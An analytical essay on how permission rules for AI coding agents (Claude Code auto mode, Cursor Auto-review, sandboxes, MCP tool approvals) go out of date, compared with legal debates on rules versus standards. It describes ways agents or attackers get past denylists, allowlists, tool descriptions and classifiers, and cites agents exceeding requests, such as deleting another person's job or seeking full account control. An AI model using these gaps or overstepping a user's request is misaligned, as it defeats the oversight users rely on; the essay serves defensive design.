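The users who still see questions approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and the high approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests more critically than others.

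Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission question in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more questions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real developers would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the questions with a classifier. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't readily explain the decline in refusals.

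Claude Code suspends broad allow rules in auto mode, because they would let commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. It recognises a broad rule by its form, such as an asterisk after an interpreter's name. This test also needs upkeep. Until version 2.1.236, for example, Claude Code left rules for a tool called Monitor in force, although Monitor also runs shell commands.

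### Cursor's changes from 2025 to 2026

Cursor's developers tried several kinds of rule within about ten months. Until July 2025, users could let the agent run commands automatically and keep a denylist of commands it must not run. The security company Backslash then reported several ways the agent could get round the denylist, according to The Hacker News (2025). Cursor decided to withdraw it. In *Executes commands without permission*, a Cursor employee told the user positron that the "denylist is being deprecated" and asked them to compare the settings with the allowlist.

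The allowlist also had matching errors. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* records a flaw that let an attacker run commands that weren't on the list. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, the same version in which it was withdrawing the blocklist. An allowlist's safer default doesn't help if the program wrongly matches a command to the list.

Users also made their allowlists too broad. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that entries for shells such as zsh, and even for the file-search program "find", gave agents more power than intended. Instead of making the allowlist more detailed, Cursor built a sandbox, which it introduced on macOS in version 2.0. Sandboxed commands could read the computer's files but write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access. Anything more needed the user's approval.

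The change log in Cursor's *Run Modes* dates the next steps. On 22 May 2026, Cursor merged its separate sandbox mode into the allowlist mode and stopped offering new users the mode that asked about every action. A week later it released Auto-review as the recommended default. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes three checks in order:

1. If the call is on the allowlist, it runs immediately.
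2. If it can run in the sandbox, it runs there.
3. Otherwise a classifier decides whether to allow it, try another approach or ask the user.

The allowlist therefore remains and is now checked first, so an old entry for "zsh" can still let a command run before the sandbox or the classifier has any effect. Claude Code sets aside such entries in auto mode, but Cursor doesn't describe a similar safeguard. Cursor also falls back on the allowlist when the sandbox fails to start, as several users reported in *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*.

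Blocklists have partly returned too, in a different form. Users can now write instructions in plain English, such as requiring approval for every Amazon cloud command, and the classifier takes them into account. Separate protections prevent the agent from deleting files or using the browser automatically. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for another way or ask for permission, so a false block is less disruptive than it was under the old list.

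Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of conversations in the new mode lead to at least one interruption, and that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The improvement is probably real, but these figures don't show how large it is, because the first is a percentage of conversations and the second is a percentage of actions.

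### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox is a structural rule based on the files and networks a command touches. The operating system enforces it while the command runs, so the command's name and wording don't matter. Anthropic says in its documentation of Claude Code's sandbox that the limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. They also apply to every program the command starts. The sandbox can stop a Python script from opening a file, which a deny rule for that file can't do.

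New commands and options therefore need no new rules. The sandbox has defaults for new files and websites, but they are not all equally strict. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and it has no network access until somebody approves a website. But it can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user excludes them. Cursor's default is similar, although in October 2026 it added an option to ask before the agent reads anything outside the project.

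The limits on files and networks depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private files if it had no network limit, or change the system to give itself network access if it had no file limit.

The sandbox also reduces the number of questions the user must answer, since a command that can do little damage needs no approval. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and only the other 720 would have required a decision from the user.

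*The Compiler May Read It* compares the sandbox with permission rules directly. It lists 15 routes by which the agent might read a protected file:

| Protection | Routes covered |
|---|---|
| Both permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The sandbox covers nine routes and the rules cover three, but these counts don't show how often an agent would take each route. The one route that only the rules cover is the agent's own tool for reading files, which it is likely to use all the time. In Claude Code, that tool runs outside the sandbox, as do outside servers and some helper programs, so the two protections complement each other.

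The five remaining routes all use a program that the rules permit. The compiler, for example, has to read the protected code to build the software. A sandbox can allow or refuse that access, but it has no information about why the compiler is reading the file.

### What a sandbox needs in upkeep

Users must keep several lists for the sandbox, beginning with the websites that commands may reach. This list starts empty in Claude Code, while Cursor's default list has almost 100 domains that developers commonly need, including github.com. Anyone can publish files on github.com, so allowing it admits much more than one company's software. Anthropic warns that such broad entries can let data out. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of trusted script hosts.

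Programs also need small pieces of information from the operating system, and a new version may need some that the sandbox blocks. *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS* describes a compiler that failed because it couldn't read the sizes of two of the processor's memory caches. Codex had no setting to allow this, so the user made a modified copy of the agent. The failure resembles Docker's trouble with new system calls, though here the sandbox blocked access to harmless information.

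A wider list can prevent such failures. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user found that zsh couldn't start in a minimal sandbox on macOS 26 because it needed to read several hardware details. Cursor's staff confirmed this but found that zsh worked in Cursor's own sandbox, which already let programs read more of them.

Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker among them and lets users exclude such commands by name. Excluded commands run with the user's full access, and Claude Code identifies them by their text, so these exceptions have the same weaknesses as other rules about commands. An ordinary allow rule can also create an exception. If a command fails in the sandbox and the agent retries it outside, a matching allow rule approves the retry without asking the user. Administrators can turn off these retries.

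The sandbox also has a list of protected files that commands can't change, even in a folder where they may otherwise write, because an agent that could edit its own settings could give itself more permissions. The list includes settings, start-up files and the folders from which Claude Code loads extensions. Whenever Anthropic adds a feature that loads instructions from a new place, its developers have to protect that place too.

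Finally, someone has to check that the sandbox is running. In Claude Code it is off by default, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless the user or administrator has set the program to stop. Cursor instead falls back on another kind of rule.

### Tools from outside servers

Agents can also use tools that other organisations provide, such as a search of a company's database. Most do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server sends the agent a list of tools with their names and descriptions. The program that runs the agent, called the host, then passes the agent's calls to the server.

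In Claude Code, a rule can allow every tool whose name begins with "get_" on a server called "github". If the server's operator adds another tool with such a name, the rule allows it immediately, whatever the tool does, so the operator can add to the user's allowlist. Claude Code limits this by requiring an allow rule to name a particular server, while a deny rule can cover all servers.

A tool's name also doesn't specify the arguments an agent will pass to it. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money. If an allowlist contains only the tool's name, the agent can send any amount to any recipient.

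The contents of an approved entry can also change. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that a server may send different descriptions later, and that MCP has no way to make the host ask for approval again. In July 2025, Check Point Research reported a related fault to Cursor. After a user approved a server's settings, someone could replace the command in them, and Cursor would run the new one without asking. According to BeyondMachines, Cursor had tied the approval to the entry's name. Since version 1.3, Cursor asks for approval again after any change to the entry, even an added space.

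Like a malware hash, this fix matches only identical contents, so it will prompt some questions about harmless edits. It also detects only changes on the user's side. An operator can change the program on a remote server without changing the user's entry.

MCP also has labels that describe what a tool does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, which MCP's March 2025 revision added. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can do irreversible damage, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside services. A host can use these labels in a structural rule, such as running read-only tools without asking the user, which would cover new tools immediately.

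But the server's operator chooses the labels, while a neutral body sets the properties of Unicode characters. Under MCP, hosts should therefore trust labels only if they trust the server, as *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains. MCP also treats a tool without labels as destructive by default. That default protects the user only if the host asks for approval before destructive calls, which the standard doesn't require. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows code from the chat program NextChat that ran tools without any approval step.

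A host can safely accept a label that only adds a restriction. Claude Code always asks before running a tool that the server has marked as needing the user's involvement, even if an allow rule covers the tool. If the label is wrong, the user answers an unnecessary question. Similarly, Claude Code applies a downloaded project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies the project's allow rules only after the user chooses to trust the project.

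### Policies written for one task

Several research projects try to avoid stale permissions by writing new ones for each job. *Progent* (2025) proposes rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule could allow payments to only one recipient. The system blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first set of rules and can revise them after each step, using what the previous tool returned. A program then applies the rules mechanically.

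Such a rule may last for only one step, so it has little time to go out of date. But if the agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, those instructions may reach the model that revises the rules. *ToolFence* guards against this by having a separate model write the policy before the agent reads any outside material. That model receives only the user's request and tool information that the host controls. The host keeps its own reviewed record of each tool's parameters and effects, so an outside server can't change the record by sending a new description.

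*Aletheia* (2026) starts from the instructions that developers already keep in a project. A language model turns each operation they describe into a permission, such as reading one file or contacting one service. The system checks these permissions against the original text and uses them to configure a sandbox. Some unneeded access remains, because permission for a whole folder can still give access to a file whose own permission has been removed.

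*Trident* (2026) sets a fixed limit on temporary permissions. An administrator writes a root policy covering everything that any task in the company may require. That policy is too broad to use alone, so a model writes a narrower one from the user's request. If the task turns out to need more, an approved call can go beyond the narrower policy but never beyond the root policy. Neither the agent nor the user can change the root policy, which prevents the widening seen in ordinary allow rules. However, only the administrator can keep it up to date. For example, it lists the suppliers that the company may pay, so when the company takes on a new supplier, no user can approve a payment to it until the administrator adds the name.

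## Rules that state a purpose and leave the case to a judge

A sandbox can stop a compiler from reading a protected file, but it can't distinguish between reasons for reading it. A purpose rule names a harm, such as leaking confidential code, and a judge decides whether a particular action would cause it, taking the reason for the action into account. The rule needs no new entries for new slang or commands, because the judge can consider things the rule's author had never heard of. But somebody has to do the judging, and legal scholars have argued for decades about when that is worth the effort.

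### The legal argument for purpose rules

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice between precise and general laws as a question of total cost. In 1983 Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, applied similar reasoning to government agencies, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, examined how the choice affects the people who have to follow the law. Their work supplies an argument for purpose rules in four steps:

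1. A precise rule is expensive to write. Its authors have to research its probable effects and agree on where to draw each line.
2. The rule fixes what the authors knew at the time, and they can't foresee every case.
3. Circumstances change, so the authors have to revise the rule. Revision is expensive too, and the rule goes on producing wrong results until they finish.
4. A purpose rule is cheap to write and can stay the same while circumstances change. The cost comes later, because somebody has to work out what the rule requires in each case.

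Purpose rules should therefore suit matters that change quickly and rarely come up. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, credit Ehrlich and Posner with observing that detailed rules go out of date faster than general ones.

Diver illustrates the choice with three possible rules about when airline pilots must stop flying:

| Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they... | Is the meaning clear? | Is it easy to apply? | Does it fit the purpose? |
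|---|---|---|---|
| have turned 60 | Yes | Yes | Poorly, since it grounds safe pilots and may let unsafe ones fly |
| pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | No | It is short, but each decision may need a long inquiry | Yes, if judges understand "unreasonable" as the author did |
| fall within a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Yes | No | Possibly very well |

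The American aviation authority set the age limit in 1959, and its wording was almost the same when Diver wrote. An exception for unusually fit pilots wouldn't avoid the problem, because the authority would have to define who qualifies. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of weightlifting and running would be clear but have little to do with flying.

Progress in medicine could also make the age limit and the tables wrong, while the "unreasonable risk" rule could remain in force as doctors changed their minds about what was risky.

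### When a precise rule is cheaper

Suppose a forum's moderators need 40 hours to write a precise rule about harassment, and another 40 whenever habits change enough to require a new version. With this rule, each decision takes one minute. With a purpose rule, which takes hardly any time to write, a moderator needs ten minutes to read the conversation and decide. The precise rule saves nine minutes per decision, so it repays the 2,400 minutes of drafting after:

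2,400 ÷ 9 ≈ 267 decisions

If the forum has 100 cases a week, the precise rule saves time overall as long as each version lasts at least about three weeks. If it has 100 cases a year, each version would have to last nearly three years. This calculation includes only the moderators' time and assumes that both rules produce equally good decisions.

Fon and Parisi's model is more general. It tells lawmakers to keep adding detail to a law until:

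cost of a little more detail = number of cases × (extra value per case + saving in judging each case)

More cases make the right-hand side larger, so they justify more detail. Faster change makes it smaller, because detail that will soon be out of date is worth less. The second result follows from Fon and Parisi's assumption that obsolescence lowers the value of detail. The model is more useful for showing that the two effects can cancel out. When cases are frequent and circumstances also change quickly, as in content moderation, nobody can tell from the model which kind of rule is better without supplying numbers.

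A precise rule also works better when cases are much alike, because it can cover most of them with few mistakes. Diver notes that agencies with crowded dockets tend to adopt the clearest rules. So do agencies, such as tax authorities, that rely on many scattered officials, because each official's use of discretion is hard to supervise.

### When people need to know the rule in advance

Another objection to purpose rules is that people can't easily predict how a judge will apply them. Kaplow points out that a precise law's content is set before anyone acts, while a judge decides much of a general law's content afterwards. If people can easily find out what a precise rule requires, they are more likely to follow it. A TikTok creator who knew exactly which words the platform blocked would have no reason to avoid others just in case.

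Predictability matters most when the aim is to deter people. Diver observes that criminal laws usually define offences fairly precisely but leave more room for judgement in sentencing. One reason is that far fewer cases reach sentencing, so judging each one carefully takes less work overall.

A vague rule can fail even when its stated purpose is right, because the people who apply it may misunderstand it. Choosing it over a precise rule trades the risk of a line drawn in the wrong place for the risk of misunderstanding, and nobody can tell from the wording alone which mistake will be more common.

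### How general laws age

Purpose rules may also go out of date, which would make these drawbacks harder to justify. Many lawmakers believe that laws should be "technology-neutral", meaning that they should describe functions or effects instead of particular devices. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Ohm argued that such general laws age in the opposite way from precise ones. A law about telephones stops applying when people switch to something else, whereas a neutral law continues to apply and may come to cover things that lawmakers never considered.

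Ohm's main example is a 1994 American law that requires telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy for the authorities to wiretap lawfully. Congress was mostly concerned with digital telephone networks and heard little about the internet. But it described the carriers in general terms, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband and internet calls. Libraries and universities objected, fearing that they would have to build surveillance access into their networks, but a court upheld the decision. Strictly speaking, this is a structural rule, because it identifies carriers by what they do, but somebody still had to judge whether internet companies belonged in the category, and a purpose rule leaves even more to such judgements.

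A precise law expires with the technology it names, so officials who want new powers have to ask the legislature again. Ohm considers this an advantage in surveillance, where the government has a history of extending its own powers. He concedes that technology-neutral laws last longer, and his argument relies on one. He thinks precise laws can safely expire only because the American constitution's general ban on unreasonable searches still applies when they do.

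His argument is strongest for rules that give somebody power, such as surveillance laws. When a rule restricts a powerful party, an automatic expiry date works against the people the rule protects. A ban on one method of leaking data would not help a company much if its agents could leak the same data by a newer method.

People can also disagree about whether a rule is out of date. A 1978 law on foreign intelligence treated calls carried by cable differently from those carried by radio. In 2007 officials told Congress that nearly all calls across the ocean had gone by satellite in 1978, so the later move to fibre-optic cables had extended the law by accident. Critics replied that both cables and satellites had carried many such calls in 1978, and that Congress had written the law with this in mind. Ohm couldn't establish who was right. Congress sided with the officials in 2008 and removed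 the distinction for foreigners abroad.

### Moderation models that read the policy

A language model can judge a case much faster than a person, so a precise rule saves less time per decision. Suppose the model reduces the extra time the forum spends on each decision under the purpose rule from nine minutes to the equivalent of six seconds. The precise rule would then save time overall only after 24,000 decisions. At 100 cases a week, each version would have to last more than four and a half years.

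Many earlier moderation programs were classifiers. People labelled thousands of messages according to a written policy, and the program learned to imitate their labels. If the policy changed, somebody had to relabel the messages and train the program again. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models, together called gpt-oss-safeguard, that apply a written policy directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer gives the model the policy along with the text to be judged. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, this lets developers introduce a new rule within hours instead of weeks.

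The update lag is therefore much shorter, but only after somebody has noticed the need for a change.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the general models they are based on, a larger commercial model and an internal moderation model called Safety Reasoner. In one test, each model judged texts under several policies at once. The other two tests used public collections of messages and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

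| Model | Texts with every policy judged correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 collection | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

The scores in the first column understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If mistakes on different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. Those rates are respectable, but a service that judges millions of messages would still make many mistakes. More recent models may do better.

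OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A trained classifier therefore makes sense for a stable policy with plenty of cases, as a precise law does. Labelled examples also go out of date. OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies to use its 2022 collection of labelled messages, because the policy had changed since the labelling.

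Judging each case also takes a lot of computing power. Maginative reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI reduces this load by using smaller, faster classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner examines. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for a verdict.

A written policy should make appeals easier, because a moderator can compare the verdict with the policy's wording. The model also writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this text may contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. A moderator handling an appeal therefore still has to read the policy and the message instead of relying on the model's explanation alone.

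### How auto mode judges an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge is a classifier that decides whether an agent may take an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Claude Code skips the classifier for its read-only tools and for edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to tools from outside servers.

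The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. The original instructions contained more than twenty rules about actions to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security, running untrusted code or interfering with other people's work.

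One example shows what a judge adds to a list of commands. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for the job, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The delete command was the right one, but the job might have belonged to somebody else. A rule denying that command would also have stopped the agent from cancelling the correct job.

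In another case, Anthropic staff asked for read-only access to billing information, but the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the assignment because the role didn't match the request.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check where the agent found a job number that the user never mentioned. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

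The current documentation from Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into levels:

1. Hard denials always block an action. The built-in one prohibits sending private data to outsiders.
2. Soft denials block other dangerous actions, but an exception or a clear request can override them.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to soft denials.
4. A request from the user overrides any remaining soft denial if it specifically describes the action.

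For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the code's history on a shared server, but a direct instruction to do so does.

Auto mode partly avoids Kaplow's objection that a general rule gets its content too late, because the classifier decides before the action takes place. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false block usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

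### The lists inside a purpose rule

The ban on sending private data to outsiders depends on who counts as an outsider. By default, the classifier treats everything as an outsider except the working folder and the shared code repositories already connected to the project. An administrator can add the company's own websites, storage areas and services to these exceptions. Anthropic recommends describing them in ordinary prose, as one would to a new engineer.

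This trust boundary is an allowlist written in sentences. It can go out of date when the company adopts a new storage service, which the classifier will block until somebody adds it to the list. If the company gives up a web domain without removing its entry, the classifier will still treat the domain as trusted, even though somebody else may have bought it.

Another part of the settings identifies production systems, the ones customers use. By default, the classifier applies a broad test and treats any computer with "prod" or "production" in its name as a production system. When an administrator lists particular systems, the list replaces this test. If a company lists its three production computers today and adds a fourth next year, the classifier will not protect the fourth as a production system, even if its name contains "production", so the more precise setting goes out of date sooner,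 as expected from the legal argument.

Anthropic also revises the built-in rules. In March, the rules blocked an agent from sending code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that others build on. The current rules allow this by default, though they still check the content and treat branches with names such as "production" separately. The purpose stayed the same, but Anthropic changed its mind about which actions served it.

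Users who add their own rules can include the marker "$defaults", which stands for the current built-in list, so they receive later changes automatically. Without the marker, their list replaces the built-in one. Claude Code's set-up command writes the list of trusted places without the marker, because it copies the built-in entries it hasn't changed into the user's file. These copies won't receive Anthropic's corrections, the same problem the Docker user had after copying the whole list of system calls.

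### How often auto mode is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reconsiders the same information with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage takes more computation but handles only a small share of the cases.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 actions in which an agent had really gone further than the user wanted:

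| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. Users would soon tire of a system that blocked one harmless action in twelve, so Anthropic had good reason to accept this tradeoff.

The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

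In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Anthropic changed the instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The difficulty resembles Diver's problem with "unreasonable risk", since the rule depends on a judgement about consent that Anthropic can't fully spell out.

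Auto mode looks better in the August 2026 comparison with paid testers, where it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. The remaining 110 would have got past both. Auto mode's performance also stayed the same throughout long sessions, while the testers' got worse.

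The difference is too large to dismiss, but the test was probably easier for the classifier than the 52 real cases. The inserted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in March the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

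Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different tasks. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes.

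Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the checks. It called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

### Rules and judgement in a model's training

Auto mode's classifier receives its instructions with each case. Developers can also train general principles into a model, which then applies them without a separate judge. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

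The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 makes much the same comparison as the legal scholars. It says that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation, but that they fail to anticipate some situations and can defeat their own purpose when followed rigidly. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgement and explains its reasons for the rules it does include. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, where it considers reliable refusal more important than avoiding the occasional wrong answer.

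The constitution also argues that a model may learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule than its developers intended, a concern with no close counterpart in the legal debate. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the user, the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than the user's needs. It could then apply that lesson to unrelated subjects.

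*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that supports part of this approach. The researchers trained models with a single principle, roughly that they should do what is best for humanity. The largest models learned to avoid several kinds of harmful behaviour that the principle didn't mention, such as expressing a desire for power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. General principles therefore seem to work better with a more capable judge, but specific ones are still useful.

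Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The 2026 version replaced it with a long explanation of the company's reasoning, while keeping the few absolute prohibitions. This combination fits the experiment's results, although the experiment didn't test such a document.

Principles that developers train into a model are harder to update than a policy the model receives with each case. A moderator can edit a written policy in an afternoon, but a change to a constitution has little effect on a model until developers retrain it. This delay matters more for a list of trusted websites than for broad values, which should change slowly.

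### When the judge changes

A rule that states a purpose can stay suitable while the judge applying it goes out of date. A language model learns most of its vocabulary from text collected before a certain date, so it may not know later slang. In a 2025 study of children's online language, Manisha Mehta and Fausto Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions from games, social media and videos. The models often failed to recognise harassment or manipulation in them. Some could be friendly or hurtful depending on the context, so a dictionary definition wouldn't have been enough.

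Newer models have replaced those four and probably know many of the expressions, but children keep inventing new ones. A moderator can help by explaining a new term in the policy. Like any enumerated entry, the explanation lags behind new usage, but it is less likely to cause false blocks than an entry in a word filter, because the model can still consider how someone used the term.

The judge's knowledge also varies between languages. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba when it reasoned at length. OpenAI points out that the test doesn't directly measure moderation, but a model that is weaker in Yoruba will probably make more mistakes when it applies the same policy to Yoruba messages.

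The same model can reach different verdicts on the same action under the same rule, because language models often choose their words partly at random. In Anthropic's results, the first stage allowed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions, or about 3.4. A single run would have produced a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs whose verdicts differed.

Variation matters because an agent may try again after a refusal. Suppose a classifier has a 17% chance of allowing a dangerous action, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it allows at least one of three attempts is:

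1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier tends to make the same mistake about consent and recognise the same clear dangers each time. The limit of three consecutive blocks also restricts how often an agent can try. But a blocklist treats a command the same way however often the agent repeats it.

The wording around a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. Both stages of auto mode use the same model, rules and information about the case. Only the final instruction differs: the model is told to be cautious in one stage and to reason carefully in the other. This difference cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

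Replacing the model can change the meaning of a rule even if its text stays the same. In OpenAI's test with several policies, gpt-oss-120b judged 32.5% of the texts entirely correctly, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which OpenAI made by training it further, judged 46.3% entirely correctly. The two models must have given different verdicts on at least 13.8% of the texts. Accuracy improved overall, but switching models would also have changed the outcome for some users who had relied on the earlier verdicts. This can happen even when the models have similar scores, since two models that each judge 90% of cases correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them.

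Ohm explains that a judge's mistake usually does less damage than a legislature's because a court's ruling directly affects only the parties to one case, and people in later cases have a reason to point out the mistake. A new model that judges every message on a platform is more like a new law than a new judge in this respect, because it can repeat a misreading thousands of times before anyone appeals.

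However, a model is easier to test than a court. In 1983 Diver imagined giving people a set of invented cases and measuring how often they agreed with one another and with the rule's author. He thought this would be expensive and give only a rough guide. A developer can run thousands of old cases through the current language model and its replacement, and read those where the verdicts differ. The comparison will miss new kinds of case, so the developer has to keep adding recent examples, and must also check whether the old labels still match the policy.

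## Drafting a rule and keeping it current

Suppose a company gives its office staff an AI agent that answers email, edits documents and looks up orders. The agent must not send customer records outside the company. The company can write this rule in four ways:

1. Blocklist of tools: the agent may use any tool except send_email and post_to_web.
2. Allowlist of tools: the agent may use only find_customer, save_document and message_colleague.
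3. Structural rule: the agent may send data from the customer database only to listed destinations, at first the company's own mail domain and storage.
4. Purpose rule: the agent must not let customer records reach outsiders who have no right to see them. A language model judges each tool call.

The two lists of tools are crude from the start. They apply no matter what the agent is sending, so they also stop it from emailing a price list.

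The structural rule needs more supporting software. The company's software labels everything the agent reads from the customer database and keeps the label on anything the agent writes from that data. Before each tool call, a checking program looks for the label and compares the destination with the list. The program has a record of which arguments hold a destination for each tool, and it withholds labelled data from any tool without such a record.

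*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the principle behind such checks: a call may send information through a channel only if everyone who reads the channel may read the information. The readers might be the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. Combining data narrows the permitted group. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), users A, B and C may read one piece of data, and users B, C and D another. Only people who may read both may read anything derived from the two:

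{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An attacker's instructions may still influence the agent, but the check limits the damage because the agent can't send labelled data to the attacker.

### Five changes

Over the next year, the company's tools and business change in five ways:

1. The agent gets a new tool, upload_file, which can send a file to any web address.
2. The supplier renames send_email to mail_send and find_customer to customer_search.
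3. The tool save_document gains an optional argument, share_with, which sends a link to any email address.
4. The customer database starts exporting records in a new compressed format.
5. The company hires a courier, which needs customers' names and addresses.

The table shows the new errors each rule would produce if nobody updated it. These results come from reasoning about the example, not from an experiment.

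| Change | Blocklist of tools | Allowlist of tools | Rule over destinations | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload tool | Miss | False block of harmless uploads | False block of records going to company storage | Probably none |
| Renamed tools | Miss | False block | False block | Probably none |
| Sharing function | Miss | Miss | Miss, unless the check refuses unknown arguments | Probably none |
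| New file format | None | None | Miss, if the file loses its label | Miss or false block |
| Courier | False block | False block | False block | False block, unless the judge knows about the contract |

Each list applies its default to the upload tool. The destination rule allows harmless files but blocks customer records, even those going to the company's own storage, until somebody adds the tool to the checking program's record. New tools are common. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared successive releases of official and popular MCP servers and found 907 added tools.

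Once send_email is renamed mail_send, the blocklist no longer covers it, and the agent can use it to email records to anyone. The allowlist contains only the search tool's old name, so the agent can no longer look up customers. The checking program has no entry for mail_send, so it won't let the agent email a record even to a colleague. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the tools MCP servers first offered had changed by the latest version, and that developers had deprecated another 22.1%. The changes include new descriptions as well as new functions, so many wouldn't affect a rule.

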